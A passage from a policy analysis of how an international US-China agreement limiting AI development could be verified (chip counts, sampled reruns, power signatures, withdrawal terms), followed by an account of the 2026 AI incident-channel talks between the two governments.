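| Undeclared data centres | Well for huge sites, poorly for small ones | Suppliers' records and building plans |
| Training or serving customers, judged by power use | Uncertain | How busy its chips are |
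| Declared training work, by repeating samples | Well in principle | Code, data and model weights, unless a sealed system does the checking |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Only with people inside the company | Nearly everything |

Counting chips is the most straightforward check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre, then ignore sites too small for a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using security cameras to show that nobody moves the chips, and comparing buildings with their designs to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Records from companies that supply data centres could help reveal undeclared sites.

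The lower the limit, the smaller the sites inspectors need to find. An H200 working at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A thousand of them could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty in 29 days on a megawatt or two of electricity, and they would be easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building. With a limit a thousand times higher, a cheater would need 100,000 of these chips for more than nine months and well over 100 megawatts. The higher limit would be far easier to police but would allow much more capable models.

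Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work that a company declares. If the company has misreported 5 percent of it, rerunning 60 pieces will catch at least one false report about 95 percent of the time, because the chance that all 60 were reported correctly is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 5 percent. But this checks only work done on chips that inspectors know about.

Power use might show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, since the two tend to produce different patterns. Reinforcement learning makes them harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers. A company could also try to disguise the pattern.

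Training spread over many places is the biggest weakness, and both works warn about it. If developers learn to combine many small clusters, inspectors can no longer ignore small sites, and if they can train on thousands of consumer devices, checks built around AI chips stop working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer would catch a given violation half the time. A cheater would get past all six once in 64 attempts, but once in eight if scattered training defeated the three that depend on chips. Many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheater.

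The easiest things to check are not quite what either side most wants to limit. Inspectors can't learn from chip counts whether a model is rewriting its own goals, which Gao Wen would forbid, or whether a company is using a new model to build the next one before Amodei's waiting period ends. To find that out, they would need logs, internal access and staff willing to talk.

### What inspection would expose

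The United States and China would expose different secrets, as with Open Skies. American companies would risk revealing the training methods that keep them ahead. A sealed computer that repeats the training work and reports only whether the results match would protect those methods, but both countries would have to trust whoever built it.

A chip count could reveal Chinese companies' smuggled chips. If Moonshot AI did use restricted Blackwell chips to develop Kimi K3, an inspector's list of serial numbers could help American officials find the smugglers and close the route. A Chinese negotiator would want an amnesty for chips already in the country, or inspectors who report only totals. Washington would dislike an amnesty because it rewards smuggling, but without one Chinese companies would have a strong motive to hide their smuggled chips, which are the ones that matter most.

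Beijing has also asked for openness from American companies. Around the start of September, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks on AI. The talks should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show, including through outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition, since it has restricted American models more than Chinese ones. But the federal framework for reviewing models is secret, so Beijing can't check this itself.

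### How either side could leave

A state that is behind in AI has reason to fear both that a limit will become permanent and that the leading state will abandon it early. An agreement that expired after two years unless both countries renewed it would ease China's fear of accepting second place forever. But it would worsen China's fear of an early US exit if the United States spent those two years preparing to race again.

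Arms control treaties often require notice before a country leaves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice, which the United States gave in 2019. Six months is nearly the whole American lead in AI. A notice period would protect China only if the limits stayed in force and inspectors remained in place until it ended.

The country with more computing power could also move faster afterward. If the United States has five times China's capacity, a training run that would take the United States one month would take China five. Negotiators could partly offset this advantage by requiring each country to keep some chips switched off under seal, with the United States sealing more. Inspectors would then see the seals break before a large run could begin.

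China would also worry that a new American president could abandon the deal. President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after his predecessor made it, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A treaty would be harder to abandon politically, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. China could protect itself by insisting on rewards it would keep if the United States withdrew, such as chips already delivered, though Washington would prefer those it could stop.

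### What the two governments have agreed

The agreements reached so far avoid almost all these questions. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

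After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, in a fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither side announced a limit on AI development. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

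The November meeting in Shenzhen produced broader language but no published agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

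Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account doesn't mention any such agreement. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

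As of early December, no public evidence shows that the incident channel is working. Kanchwala says the status of both the channel and the dialogue is unclear. The Shenzhen summit may have been the exchange promised for November. By contrast, the White House said in September that a new board for trade talks had already started work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even so, an incident channel is much easier for China to accept than a limit on capability. It doesn't freeze the gap between the two countries, slow any Chinese company or let foreigners into a data centre, and either country can stop using it without falling behind. It also makes each country less likely to mistake the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, a danger Xiao described in May. If American companies have the most advanced models, they may also have the most serious accidents to report,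 so the burden of reporting could fall first on the United States.

The same features make the channel weak evidence that either side would accept a real limit. A leading country that wanted to contain China would welcome the channel, because it would give up nothing and might learn about Chinese failures. The channel could also cause suspicion if the two countries disagree about what to report. For example, Washington might treat the copying of American models as a security incident, while Beijing would call it ordinary competition.

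Washington and Moscow also began with modest steps. They set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, a year before their first limits on long-range missiles. But a channel is useful only if both sides use it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government that reported an embarrassing AI accident before the other side found out would reveal more about its intentions than the announcement of the channel did.
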